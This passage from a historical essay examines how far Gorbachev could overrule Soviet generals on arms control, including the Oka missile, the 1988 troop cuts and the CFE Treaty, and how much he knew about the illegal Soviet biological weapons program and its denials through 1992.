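The wording leaves unclear whether the missiles already in service could fly 600 kilometers or only a modified version could. If they could, Shultz had been right to count them, and the military's main grievance was unfounded. Even if only the modified version could, the Americans had good reason to worry about leaving the missile out. The paper also illustrates Legro's point about expertise. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, a small circle of top military men and the missile's developers knew it could fly farther than its tested range. Nobody has shown that Gorbachev knew this in April, when it would have helped him argue with his own marshals.

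### The CIA's assessment in October 1987

In *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence concluded that discontented officers did not seriously threaten Gorbachev. He had asserted himself from his first hours in power, when he kept senior officers out of his predecessor's funeral. In July 1985 he reportedly told the high command in Minsk that the party ran the military, not the other way around. He had also set up a group in the Central Committee, led by a military arms control expert, to check the advice he got from the armed forces.

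The analysts thought the firings after Rust's flight had probably intimidated most senior officers, but that some younger ones might welcome the vacancies. They also noted that the military was politically loyal by habit and divided over Gorbachev's program. Some military theorists expected a modernized economy to produce better weapons eventually.

The CIA saw more danger to Gorbachev in the Politburo and the Central Committee, where most members did not owe him their positions. It expected pressure on him to grow by 1990, when the leadership would have to decide on the next generation of weapons. The assessment was largely right about the next three years, although the analysts admitted they usually had to work from secondary sources. They were too confident in calling Yazov "politically compliant". He mostly complied until August 1991, when he joined the coup against Gorbachev.

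### The troop cuts of 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men without waiting for NATO to do the same. The plan included withdrawing six tank divisions and more than 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Gelman (1989), in *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction*, found that bad economic news had pressured the leadership into the cuts. During 1988 Soviet leaders realized how large the budget deficit was and how dangerous the shortage of consumer goods had become. They had little hope of dealing with either unless they cut military spending.

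Officers had argued against unilateral cuts all year. In February General Ivan Tretyak, the head of air defense, said that Khrushchev's troop cuts in the late 1950s had dealt "a terrible blow at our defense capacity". In the summer General Lobov, first deputy chief of the General Staff, recalled that the Soviet Union had withdrawn 1,000 tanks and 20,000 soldiers from East Germany in 1980 and received nothing in return. Akhromeyev told an audience in Stockholm in September that unilateral steps were "practically impossible", although he later said the government had been discussing them since the summer. He was still publishing warnings a week before Gorbachev's speech (Lambeth, 1990, *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*).

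After the speech most officers supported the decision in public, but Tretyak protested openly when his own service took a large cut. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the new chief of the General Staff, acknowledged that many officers had "dragged their feet" over the more defensive posture Gorbachev wanted. In July 1989 Gorbachev told the Soviet parliament that the marshals had asked him to bear in mind a complaint that he and the Defense Council were moving too sharply.

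That same month he overruled Yazov and released 176,000 students whom the army had drafted. Yazov protested in public and later complained that most of them had held the specialist jobs that mattered most for combat readiness. He said their departure would leave more than 700 tanks and 900 infantry fighting vehicles without crews in the Soviet forces abroad alone. The release had nothing to do with a treaty, and foreign governments were not pressing for it.

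Akhromeyev's retirement became public at the same time as the troop cuts, and many Western observers, including Lambeth, concluded that he had resigned in protest. Akhromeyev denied it. In an interview the next month, he said that he was 66, that the job took fourteen or fifteen hours a day and that he had asked to be relieved. Gelman accepted that he had retired for his health and noted that people had expected it for some time. Lambeth remained doubtful, partly because Akhromeyev went straight to a demanding post as Gorbachev's personal adviser. He thought the marshal had lost the argument and did not want to be the one to carry out the cuts.

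In a television debate in October 1989, Akhromeyev admitted that he had opposed the cuts. This supports Lambeth's account of the disagreement but does not settle why Akhromeyev left. Whatever his reasons, the country's most respected officer lost an argument about the size of the army and then went to work for Gorbachev, who had overruled him. He did not organize resistance among the generals.

### Tanks beyond the Urals and divisions in the navy

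The military resisted more effectively over the CFE Treaty, which 22 countries signed on 19 November 1990. The treaty limited tanks, armored vehicles, artillery and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals, and required the Soviet Union to destroy much of what it held above the limits. But it did not cover Siberia, so the Soviet Union did not have to destroy equipment it had moved east of the Urals before the signing.

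The Soviet military moved a great deal of military equipment in the months before the treaty was signed. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written just before the signing, put the total at 15,000 or more tanks, 15,000 to 20,000 artillery pieces and 25,000 armored vehicles. It concluded that Moscow would destroy less than half of what people had expected. The foundation is a conservative American think tank and was making a case against Soviet conduct, so its figures are better treated as rough estimates. Moving the equipment did not break the treaty, but it defeated much of the treaty's purpose.

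In a second maneuver, which was harder to defend, the Soviet military had reassigned army divisions to the navy's coastal defense forces, and Moscow then claimed that the treaty did not cover those forces. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American government commentary on the eventual settlement, says that the data the Soviet Union handed over when the treaty was signed left out more than 6,000 weapons. After corrections, almost 5,500 were still missing. They belonged to coastal defense, the naval infantry, the civil defense organization and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's long-range missiles. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet interpretation.

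It is unclear who ordered these moves or how much Gorbachev knew about them in advance. Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, wrote in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* (1995) that the General Staff strongly opposed counting the disputed weapons. He also wrote that the signatories delayed ratification until the dispute was over, so Gorbachev risked losing the whole treaty over a few thousand weapons.

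In May 1991 Moiseyev went to Washington to settle the matter. He met President George Bush on 20 May, according to a guide to the files at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. Lunev writes that Gorbachev had ordered Moiseyev not to come home until he had resolved the problem, while Yazov had told him he would disarm the disputed divisions only over Yazov's dead body. Lunev also writes that an American general suggested hiding the divisions in the Interior Ministry. Lunev gives no source for any of this, and the general's suggestion seems unlikely, since the American government had led the objections for months. But it is at least plausible that Gorbachev and Yazov gave Moiseyev contradictory instructions.

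The two governments reached agreement on 1 June, and all the signatories met in Vienna on 14 June to make it binding. The compromise let both sides keep their own reading of the treaty. The Soviet navy kept its divisions and their weapons, subject to inspection, and the Soviet Union promised to give up an equal number of weapons from other units. The figures come from the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), except for the last row. That row comes from the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which contains a separate pledge about equipment already beyond the Urals.

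| | Tanks | Armored vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Held by naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Extra cuts elsewhere to make up for both | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |
| Held by the Strategic Rocket Forces and exempted from the limits | none | 1,701 | none |
| To be destroyed or converted beyond the Urals, 1991–1995 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 |

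The military did rather well out of this. It kept the naval divisions, and for 753 of the armored vehicles it gave up, it only had to replace the seats along one side with ammunition racks, which turned them into a type the treaty did not limit. The 14,500 weapons in the last row are about a quarter of what the Heritage Foundation thought had crossed the Urals. But the other governments got the principle they cared about most, because from then on nearly every weapon of these types on land west of the Urals counted, whichever service held it. Half of the 933 tanks had to go within the treaty area, and the Soviet side agreed to round that up to 467 after American lawyers pointed out that half was not a whole number.

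### The coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991, while Gorbachev was again on holiday in Crimea, eight officials announced that they had taken power. Several came from the weapons complex or worked closely with it. They included Yazov, KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov, and Alexander Tizyakov, who had run an arms plant in Sverdlovsk. Another was Oleg Baklanov, deputy head of the Defense Council and former party secretary for the defense industry.

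Other senior officers helped the plotters. General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces, went to Crimea with the group that confronted Gorbachev. Akhromeyev flew back to Moscow from his holiday to offer his help, and killed himself after the coup failed. But the plotters also included the vice president, the prime minister, the interior minister and the head of a farmers' organization, so the coup was not simply a revolt by the weapons complex.

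The plotters acted to stop Gorbachev from signing a treaty the next day that would have given the Soviet republics much more power, so arms control was not the immediate cause either. Seo (1993), in *Reform Debate Between the High Command and Various Civilian Authorities*, argues that Gorbachev and the high command had by then made a kind of contract, in which the military supported him and he kept the country together, and that the coup followed when he broke it. Such a bargain could also help explain why the military got away with so much over the CFE Treaty. In the winter of 1990 Gorbachev needed the army to hold the union together and may not have wanted another fight with it over tanks.

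The coup collapsed within three days, partly because some commanders would not use force for it. The plotters could not keep control of the country even though they included the defense minister and the head of the KGB. Gorbachev's earlier victories look more impressive because some of the men he overruled were eventually willing to remove him. They had accepted the loss of the Oka, the troop cuts and the CFE settlement without trying to remove him.

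### Whether the military obstructed or obeyed

Shevardnadze complained that the General Staff was obstructing the troop cuts, and there is plenty of evidence that the military obstructed arms control more broadly. Officers fought the Oka decision for months after Gorbachev made it, and the drafters of the October 1987 paper wanted to hide the missile's range. The military also found ways around the CFE Treaty's limits almost as soon as it was signed. Seo describes the military's behavior more mildly, writing that the high command "grudgingly accepted" the arms agreements as accomplished facts while keeping the ability to behave differently later.

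Seo's description fits the evidence better. When Gorbachev gave a definite order that other people could check, the military carried it out. It destroyed the Okas, released the students and withdrew the first tanks from Eastern Europe on schedule. The military got its way more often on details, where officers drew up the data and decided which unit belonged to which service. Even there it had to concede once the Americans had counted the weapons themselves and refused to proceed.

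None of Gorbachev's successes came cheaply, though, and each needed more than his formal authority.

| Decision | What it took |
|---|---|
| Giving up the Oka | An American demand, talks without Akhromeyev, a new defense minister after Rust's flight, and months of pressure with threats of party discipline |
| The troop cuts of 1988 | A budget crisis, months of internal argument, a public promise at the United Nations and a new chief of the General Staff |
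| Releasing the students in 1989 | Gorbachev's insistence, in the face of public protests from Yazov |
| The CFE settlement of 1991 | Objections from 21 governments, a delay in ratification, a compromise that left the naval divisions intact and, if Lunev is right, a direct order to Moiseyev |

Gorbachev could not have spent this much effort on every Soviet weapon. He won when he thought an issue was important enough to fight over and knew what to ask for. In the two treaty disputes, the Americans told him what to ask for by naming the missile or counting the tanks. Rust's flight was luck. A less determined leader could easily have let the generals keep the Oka, and the treaty might have taken longer or failed.

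### Officers and factories

Most of this resistance came from officers, whose interests often differed from those of weapons makers. A troop cut ended officers' careers and sent them home to a country that was short of apartments and jobs. A factory lost nothing when the army disbanded a division, and the state had already paid for the tanks that went to scrap. Many officers also had reasons to accept some cuts. NATO was developing precise new conventional weapons, which Soviet industry would struggle to match without better technology. Lambeth argues that the General Staff accepted Gorbachev's economic reforms partly because it hoped that accepting fewer weapons would get it better ones later.

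Factory directors could not wait that long. Makarov, who had persuaded Ustinov to take a few dozen surplus missiles, needed orders to keep his workers employed that year. But Gorbachev at first asked little of the factories. The Directorate of Intelligence believed that heavy investment in the late 1970s and early 1980s had given the defense industry enough capacity to build most of what the military expected to buy through 1989. Gorbachev could therefore put new money into civilian machinery without much immediate harm to weapons production. The INF Treaty ended some production, but Gorbachev had been in power for several years before the government began trying to cut output more broadly and move plants to civilian work.

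We know much less about how the defense industry fought back, because public arguments with generals left more evidence than private ones with ministers and factory directors. The presence of Baklanov and Tizyakov in the coup suggests that some of the industry's leaders had become as hostile as the marshals. But the cuts of 1987 to 1991 mainly tested whether Gorbachev could overrule officers. Only a small General Staff directorate ran the military side of the biological program, and most of the people who depended on the program worked in research institutes and production plants. Gorbachev had been able to dismiss Sokolov, and he could surely have dismissed the head of the 15th Directorate. But closing Biopreparat's institutes would have meant finding other work for thousands of scientists and technicians, which his decisions on the Oka and the tank divisions had not required.

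## What Gorbachev knew about the biological program and why he did not end it

Soon after he came to power, Gorbachev turned down a "colossal new plan" from the weapons complex for a Soviet version of Reagan's space weapons. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* summarizes a 2009 talk in which Hoffman, the journalist who brought Katayev's papers to light, described this decision. Hoffman called the biological weapons program, by contrast, an "unexplained and difficult black hole" in Gorbachev's record.

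There are four main explanations for why Gorbachev did not end the program. The military may have lied to him about it, or he may have known the truth and gone along with it. By the time Western governments confronted him in 1990, he may have been too weak to take on the people who ran it, or too busy with a collapsing empire to try. More than one explanation can be true, and some fit 1987 better than 1990. Gorbachev's closest aide gave Hoffman a version of the first, saying the military had promised Gorbachev that it would shut the program down and never did. If so, Gorbachev knew about the program but thought it was ending.

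### The plan to destroy the stocks

The earliest evidence of what Gorbachev knew dates from November 1986, twenty months after he took office. Leitenberg found that by then the Politburo was discussing biological weapons under the label "special problems". It was considering a proposal to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program.

The Politburo took up the stockpiles because of the negotiations for a treaty banning chemical weapons. Soviet officials expected that treaty to bring inspectors onto their sites, who might have found biological weapons while looking for chemical ones. The prospect of these inspections did more to get the stockpiles onto the Politburo's agenda than the BWC had in eleven years.

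The military would have lost little under this plan. The stockpiles contained older strains with no genetic modifications, while the institutes were working on more advanced ones. The standby plants could have produced new stocks on order. Destroying the stocks would have removed the evidence hardest to explain away, but the program would have remained illegal.

Even so, the destruction went slowly. The Politburo set an eighteen-month deadline, but the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat kept getting extensions, the last in 1990. Leitenberg says the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Pasechnik defected that October, so fear of exposure may have prompted it more than the deadline did, though nobody has shown a connection. Advanced research and some production continued throughout.

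The 1986 papers are the best evidence that Gorbachev was complicit. He chaired the Politburo, which must have known the stockpiles existed because it was planning to destroy them. It is less clear what he personally understood about the research that would continue. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and the repeated extensions fit the aide's story that the military broke a promise.

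The papers are also evidence against the idea that Gorbachev was too weak to end the program, at least in these years. In 1987 he gave up the Oka missile and replaced his defense minister. He had enough authority then to send someone he trusted to find out what the biological institutes were doing, but there is no sign that he did. No foreign government was pressing him about the institutes, and the treaties he wanted did not depend on them.

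### The Foreign Ministry's retreat in January 1990

After Pasechnik defected, Soviet officials expected questions from the West. They first argued about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which the government still blamed on natural causes. An internal note of 19 December 1989, one of eight documents from Katayev's files that Hoffman published, mentions persistent questions about the outbreak from abroad and within the Soviet Union, and records a high-level decision to keep to the official story. But it also hints that the military compound might have been involved, so at least some of the officials defending the story doubted it.

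On 5 January 1990 Shevardnadze's Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution for the Central Committee. It proposed telling Western governments that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the Americans about the accident and other biological weapons questions. This fell short of a confession, but the ministry was already conceding something by calling the event an accident, and an investigation could reach an unwelcome conclusion.

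Yazov, the defense minister, objected on 10 January. He said there had been no accident at the compound, and he opposed any exchange of information because it would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. The same argument would have ruled out any honest statement about the program, and it got stronger each time the government repeated the denial.

Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, gave way the next day. He blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the passage came out of the resolution. Two Central Committee officials still complained that he should not have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them was Katayev, and outsiders know about the dispute only because he kept the papers.

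This exchange shows that the Foreign Ministry wanted to be slightly more open and that the Defense Ministry could stop it within a week, but not that Gorbachev knew about the dispute. He had personally bypassed the generals over the Oka, but in January 1990 Shevardnadze's deputy backed down, and the papers do not show that anyone had asked Gorbachev to choose before then.

### The protest and Zaikov's letter

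On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest. They told Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, that their governments had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons program. Bessmertnykh took detailed notes. Leitenberg's date of mid-March is probably a mistake, because his testimony also says that the high-level Western approaches began in May.

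Gorbachev asked for a report, and the next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defense industry, sent him a three-page letter, with a copy to Shevardnadze. Zaikov admitted that by 1985 the Defense Ministry had twelve "recipes", or prepared biological agents, and the means of using them. The BWC had by then been in force for ten years, and the Soviet government had declared when it joined that it had no such weapons. After reading the letter, Gorbachev could not honestly deny that his country had broken the treaty.

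But the letter was also misleading. Hoffman calls it "a very selective spin" on the program and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, including the president, as well as to the world. Zaikov covered 40 to 50 facilities in three pages, so he must have left out nearly everything about how they worked. His figure of twelve also stopped at 1985, the year Gorbachev took power, which made the weapons look like a problem Gorbachev had inherited. Leitenberg counts thirteen agents that the military had tested by 1990, along with the systems to deliver them. The difference between twelve and thirteen may only reflect how they were counted, but the testing continued after Brezhnev's generation.

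Zaikov also told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same thing. When Alibek asked Soviet intelligence that spring to name an active American weapons site, it could not. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had given up their program, but that they may not have told the civilians who made decisions. Zaikov may therefore have believed what he wrote. The claim still did damage because it gave Gorbachev a reason to think that a confession would expose only the Soviet side.

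On the day he wrote the letter, Zaikov also signed a note on the coming talks with James Baker, the American secretary of state. Its other signatories included Shevardnadze, Yazov and KGB head Kryuchkov. The CC CPSU Politburo (1990) approved the accompanying instructions on 16 May. They cover missiles, tanks, Germany, nuclear testing and chemical weapons, followed by a short paragraph on biological weapons. Shevardnadze was to praise the consultations already under way, promise to remove concerns "as far as possible" before the treaty's review conference in September 1991, and propose an agreement on openness.

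Officials had probably drafted most of this before the ambassadors called, but they did not rewrite the paragraph afterwards to admit anything. Nobody reading it could have guessed that two governments had just accused the Soviet Union of running a secret weapons program.

### Writing the denial

On 17 May Baker and Shevardnadze drove to Zagorsk, northeast of Moscow, to see its monastery. The town also had one of the Defense Ministry's three main biological institutes. Only two interpreters were in the car with them, so Baker handed Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out." Two days earlier, Zaikov had addressed his letter to Shevardnadze as well as Gorbachev, and Shevardnadze's own ministry had fought Yazov over the subject in January. Shevardnadze may not have known much about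 the program, but he knew enough that his answer was dishonest.

President Bush and Gorbachev discussed the program privately at Camp David on 2 June. Gorbachev sometimes told Western leaders that he did not know and would find out. He also said the Soviet Union had no such weapons and that he had heard the Americans did. The Spectator (1993) reported that he "flatly denied" the allegations when British and American leaders raised them at summits.

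Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in Paris in July, and the two were due to meet again near Lake Baikal on 1 August. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to prepare an answer. Katayev kept both the draft and the final talking points.

The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), says "We have no biological weapons" and claims that no current activity in the Soviet Union would breach the treaty. Both statements remained in the final version, *Biological weapons*. The first may have been close to the truth in a narrow sense if the military had by then finished destroying its stocks, but the second was false because the offensive research had not stopped. Both were in the present tense, so Shevardnadze did not have to discuss the previous fifteen years.

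In the draft, the officials wrote only that the country's political leadership had looked into compliance. In the final text, they added that it had also taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure that the Soviet Union complied rigorously. They may have added this only to sound convincing. But the leadership had in fact ordered the stocks destroyed, and Gorbachev may have thought that this order, or a later one, had dealt with the violation. That would fit what his aide told Hoffman.

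In the rest of the text, the Soviets offered to let the Americans visit any biological facility named in the American paper and to let American scientists work there. The final version added an offer of joint research on defense against biological weapons. It also said that Moscow was considering a law to make breaches of the treaty a crime, which could have put some of the program's managers on trial.

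Shevardnadze delivered the denial. His memoirs call it only "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here" and add that lying is always unproductive.

The VPK and Biopreparat also wrote a formal reply to the May protest. Alibek delivered it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. According to Alibek, Karpov told him that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that nothing in the reply was true. Karpov had tried to soften the official line in January, but his ministry was now passing on a reply he believed was false.

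### The visits of January 1991

The offer of visits was risky because it would let foreigners into buildings that officials had just lied about. In August Shevardnadze had said that Moscow could receive American specialists that year, but the two sides spent months negotiating the terms. The KGB later told a government inquiry that in early December the Council of Ministers had ordered officials to destroy the records of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, including the autopsy results. The order's title described it as a decision on work on "special issues", a label much like the one the Politburo had used in 1986.

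The first British and American team arrived at Biopreparat's institutes in January 1991, and the staff's rehearsed explanations made the team more suspicious. Until then the Western case had depended heavily on one defector. Now the two governments also had their own experts' observations.

The visitors' suspicions did not change the Soviet answer. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Bush, Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers, ambassadors or other senior officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze to close the program, without success. The Americans handed over successive versions of a CIA summary of what Pasechnik had said. The British took the harder line and opposed giving the Soviets return visits to Western sites, because that would treat the two sides as equally suspect.

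If Alibek's account of the December 1991 return visit is right, the British had reason to worry. But the Soviet government would probably not have agreed to one-sided inspections, since it did not officially admit that there was anything to inspect.

### How much Gorbachev knew

Leitenberg told Congress that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program. Hoffman, who worked from the same official's papers, is more cautious. He writes that Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear, but that Zaikov's letter shows Gorbachev was told "some details" on 15 May.

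Leitenberg and Hoffman disagree less than they seem to. Leitenberg makes his claim while describing Gorbachev's denials of the program to Bush, Thatcher and Baker, which came after the protest. Zaikov's letter is enough to show that Gorbachev knew of the violation during that period. Hoffman does not dispute this, and said in his 2009 talk that Gorbachev "certainly knew many of the details" by then.

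They differ over the years from 1985 to May 1990. The discussions of November 1986 support Leitenberg, because Gorbachev could hardly have chaired a Politburo that was planning to destroy biological weapons without learning that the country had some. Zaikov's letter suggests that Gorbachev knew less. If he had followed the program closely, he would not have needed a basic report on it, and Zaikov would have taken a bigger risk in misleading him. But a busy leader might ask for a written summary of something he already knew, particularly on the day after a foreign protest.

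According to some accounts, only Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and Kryuchkov knew everything about the program. This is hard to believe, because Zaikov sent Gorbachev a misleading letter about it. Gorbachev probably knew from late 1986 that the Soviet Union had illegal biological weapons, and thought of them mainly as stocks that the military was getting rid of. He may have known much less about Biopreparat's research. But from May 1990 two foreign governments were telling him that the program was much larger than those stocks, and he had their papers as well as Zaikov's letter. If he was still ignorant after that, it was because he did not try very hard to find out.

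Leitenberg also seems harsher on Gorbachev in his testimony than in *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), the history he wrote with Zilinskas. In the testimony, he asks why Gorbachev failed to abolish the program. According to the book's abstract, Gorbachev "tried to end the program", although Western governments never got clear evidence that he had succeeded. Both descriptions can be defended, because Gorbachev's government ordered the stocks destroyed but planned from the start to keep the research.

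### Whether he was too weak or too busy

By May 1990 Gorbachev was in serious trouble. Lithuania had declared independence in March, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe was falling apart, and the economy was failing. Matlock reported that Gorbachev seemed "less a man in control" than "an embattled leader", in a cable published by the National Security Archive (2020), an American research group. On 18 May Baker spent five hours with Gorbachev and afterwards told Bush that "Germany definitely overloads his circuits right now." Baker thought Shevardnadze seemed distracted and a little overwhelmed on the day of their trip to Zagorsk. Shevardnadze read out his whole arms control brief in front of his delegation, which he did not usually do, and Baker took this as a sign that the military was gaining influence.

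Over the following year, food ran short in Moscow and other cities, Yeltsin became a serious rival, and in late 1990 Gorbachev turned to hardliners. Leitenberg calls this the weakest and most difficult period of Gorbachev's time in office. Closing the program would have meant confronting Yazov and Kryuchkov, on whom Gorbachev increasingly depended.

But Gorbachev could still defy his own side when he thought something was important enough. The instructions he took to the Washington summit ruled out a united Germany in NATO, but there, about two weeks after Zaikov's letter, he accepted that the Germans could choose their own alliance. This was a far larger concession than shutting some biological institutes, and it was bound to infuriate the military. A year later he also settled the dispute over the CFE Treaty. So the explanation that he was too weak to end the biological program is only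 partly convincing. He had limited authority left and used it on Germany, the economy and holding the country together.

Gorbachev also had personal reasons to avoid the subject. Hoffman suggests he feared that a full admission would damage his image abroad and "new thinking", as he called his foreign policy. Western leaders had trusted him partly because he seemed more honest than his predecessors. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union's annual declarations to other BWC members had all claimed that it did only defensive work. If he had confessed in 1987, he could have blamed Brezhnev for nearly everything, but by the summer of 1990 he would also have had to explain his own government's statements.

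### Why Washington and London kept it private

Western governments also had reasons not to press Gorbachev about the program. Bush did not mention it to him at the Malta summit in December 1989, a few weeks after Pasechnik defected. British and American officials were still questioning Pasechnik, and the Berlin Wall had just come down. When the two governments did protest in May 1990, they told Moscow that they hoped to settle the matter without a public discussion.

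Western leaders did not want to weaken Gorbachev further. They needed him to let Germany unite peacefully, withdraw his troops from Eastern Europe and sign treaties on nuclear and conventional weapons. A public scandal over germ warfare could have cost him support in the West and helped his opponents at home. It could also have made the US Senate reluctant to approve another treaty with a government that was breaking an old one. Western leaders may also have remembered that the public accusation over Sverdlovsk in 1980 had led only to the story about meat.

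By 1990, though, a public accusation might have worked better than it had ten years earlier. The Soviet press was much freer, and Shevardnadze had already admitted the Krasnoyarsk radar violation before a parliament whose deputies could question ministers. The December 1989 note on Sverdlovsk shows that people inside the country were asking about the outbreak. If London and Washington had published what they knew, Soviet journalists and deputies could have pursued the matter, and Gorbachev might have had allies who did not owe their jobs to the program.

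Because the diplomacy was private, only people who already knew the secret heard the argument, and the Soviet government could repeat the same denial fifteen times without facing public consequences. Soviet records of the conversations, which may be unfair to Bush, show him hedging the accusation by saying he was not sure. Gorbachev could have concluded from this that he did not need to act soon.

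Keeping quiet may still have been the right choice. Germany united in October 1990, the CFE Treaty followed in November, and the treaty on strategic missiles was ready in July 1991. These changes probably made Europe safer than closing Biopreparat would have. But keeping quiet also meant that the biological program was still running when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Yeltsin had to deal with it.

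### Why the pressure that worked on missiles was missing

The Americans had refused to conclude a strategic arms treaty until Moscow dealt with the Krasnoyarsk radar. They set no such condition for biological weapons, although they had things that Gorbachev badly wanted. In May 1990 he asked Baker for a loan, saying "We need some oxygen." According to the National Security Archive's summary, Baker replied that Soviet support for Cuba and pressure on Lithuania were obstacles. At the Washington summit Gorbachev personally pleaded with Bush for a trade agreement, and Bush signed it despite criticism over Lithuania so that Gorbachev would have at least one success to take home. Bush signed the strategic arms treaty the following summer, again without first requiring Moscow to close the biological program.

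The Americans were also resisting inspection themselves. In the same May talks, Gorbachev suggested inspecting two ships a year for nuclear cruise missiles. Baker refused even this, and admitted that the United States would prefer that no foreign inspector ever board an American ship. The navy had its reasons, and the missiles were legal, but the refusal was awkward for a government asking to visit secret Soviet laboratories, and it helped anyone in Moscow who wanted to insist on equal treatment.

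The Americans could also say exactly what they wanted done about the Oka. Gorbachev had to give up one type of missile, which both sides could count. To end the biological program, he would have needed to know which of several dozen institutes were doing offensive research, which projects inside them to stop, and which scientists to keep working on vaccines. The Western papers could list suspicious sites, but only people inside the program could have told him the rest.

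Those people also had the most to lose. Gorbachev had a group in the Central Committee that could check what the armed forces told him about missiles, but on biological weapons, Central Committee staff helped silence the Foreign Ministry. The intelligence services, which might have told him that the American threat was imaginary, answered to Kryuchkov and Yazov. Zaikov reported to him on the program in May, and in July the officials who met in Zaikov's office wrote the denial.

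Gorbachev could have gone around his own officials to find out what they were hiding. He could have sent a scientist he trusted to Obolensk or Koltsovo, two of Biopreparat's main institutes, with an order for full access, or told Pasechnik's former colleagues that they could speak freely. He might also have used the Western visits to learn more. None of this would have required a new treaty or a vote in the Politburo. But he would have had to want to know, and once he knew, he would have had to either close the program or keep lying about it with full knowledge.

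## Whether the program ended after 1991

Boris Yeltsin inherited the program when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. He could admit to it more easily than Gorbachev could, because he had not been denying it to Western leaders and could blame the communists. Within a few months he had confessed and ordered the work to stop. Much of it did stop, but nobody outside Russia has established whether the order ever took full effect in the Defense Ministry's own laboratories.

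### Yeltsin's decree

In April 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged that the program had violated the BWC for about twenty years, and he ordered it closed (Zilinskas 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*). Leitenberg says that the Americans forced him to admit this. Yeltsin also promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would dismiss the officers who had run the program, but he never did. The men who had advised him in January to continue the program kept their posts. According to *Russia Biological Overview*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), many of the program's military chiefs went on to control Russia's biological defense work and the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament.

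Leitenberg blames Yeltsin, whom he calls "inept and disinterested". In his 2016 paper, Zilinskas puts more of the blame on the Defense Ministry, which kept its institutes running and their work secret. For 1992, at least, Leitenberg seems closer to the truth. Having just admitted to an illegal program, Yeltsin could have replaced a few generals without much explanation, as Gorbachev had replaced Sokolov. That would have been harder after October 1993, when Yeltsin relied on army tanks to defeat his opponents in parliament and so had good reason not to quarrel with the ministry over laboratories.

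Compliance with the decree was soon in doubt. BWC members had agreed in 1991 to include past weapons programs in their annual reports. Russia's report for 1992 left out Biopreparat, the Sverdlovsk outbreak and all the genetic engineering. NTI relays the claim that generals who wanted to continue the program were responsible for the omissions. Another defector reportedly told the British that weapons work was continuing at some sites.

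### The Trilateral Statement

By September 1992 the American and British governments were saying the program was still running, and they got Russia to agree to the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. The statement allowed experts to visit any non-military biological site in Russia, take samples and interview staff, and Russian experts could make return visits to similar American and British sites. For military sites, the three governments only set up working groups to agree on the terms of visits, which would also have to be reciprocal.

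Leitenberg writes that Russia committed itself to opening the Defense Ministry's facilities, but it did so only in principle. Russian negotiators could still prevent the visits by never agreeing on the terms, and he says they "ran these negotiations into the ground" between 1993 and 1996. President Bill Clinton and his officials repeatedly appealed to Yeltsin, but he had lost interest. NTI adds that all three governments had more pressing business and that the visits to civilian sites had also caused problems. The visits were supposed to be reciprocal, which gave the Russians a respectable reason to delay, since the Americans had biodefense secrets too.

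Military officials from the two countries tried again in December 1998, when they met at a Russian military academy in Tambov and agreed in principle to exchange visits to their biodefense facilities, but the Russian laboratories stayed closed. Senator Richard Lugar, who had co-sponsored the law that paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, once traveled to the institute at Kirov after hearing that he might get in, but officials turned him away at the last minute.

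### Biopreparat after the money ran out

Biopreparat had begun to shrink before Yeltsin's decree. According to Zilinskas, Gorbachev approved a secret order in 1987 to scale the program back gradually. The Health Ministry soon gave up its part in the weapons work, and Biopreparat's institutes began receiving less money. This makes Gorbachev's record look somewhat better, although weapons research continued.

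After 1991 the institutes could hardly pay their staff. Jonathan Tucker, an American arms control specialist, described the results in "Bioweapons from Russia," a 1999 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Koltsovo lost an estimated 3,500 people between the late 1980s and 1994. Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates, because some directors dismissed junior staff to keep their best people. Senior scientists' salaries were about $100 a month and often went unpaid. Domaradskij, who had helped to build Biopreparat, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and to the president of Kalmykia, a small Russian republic, a year later, but neither replied.

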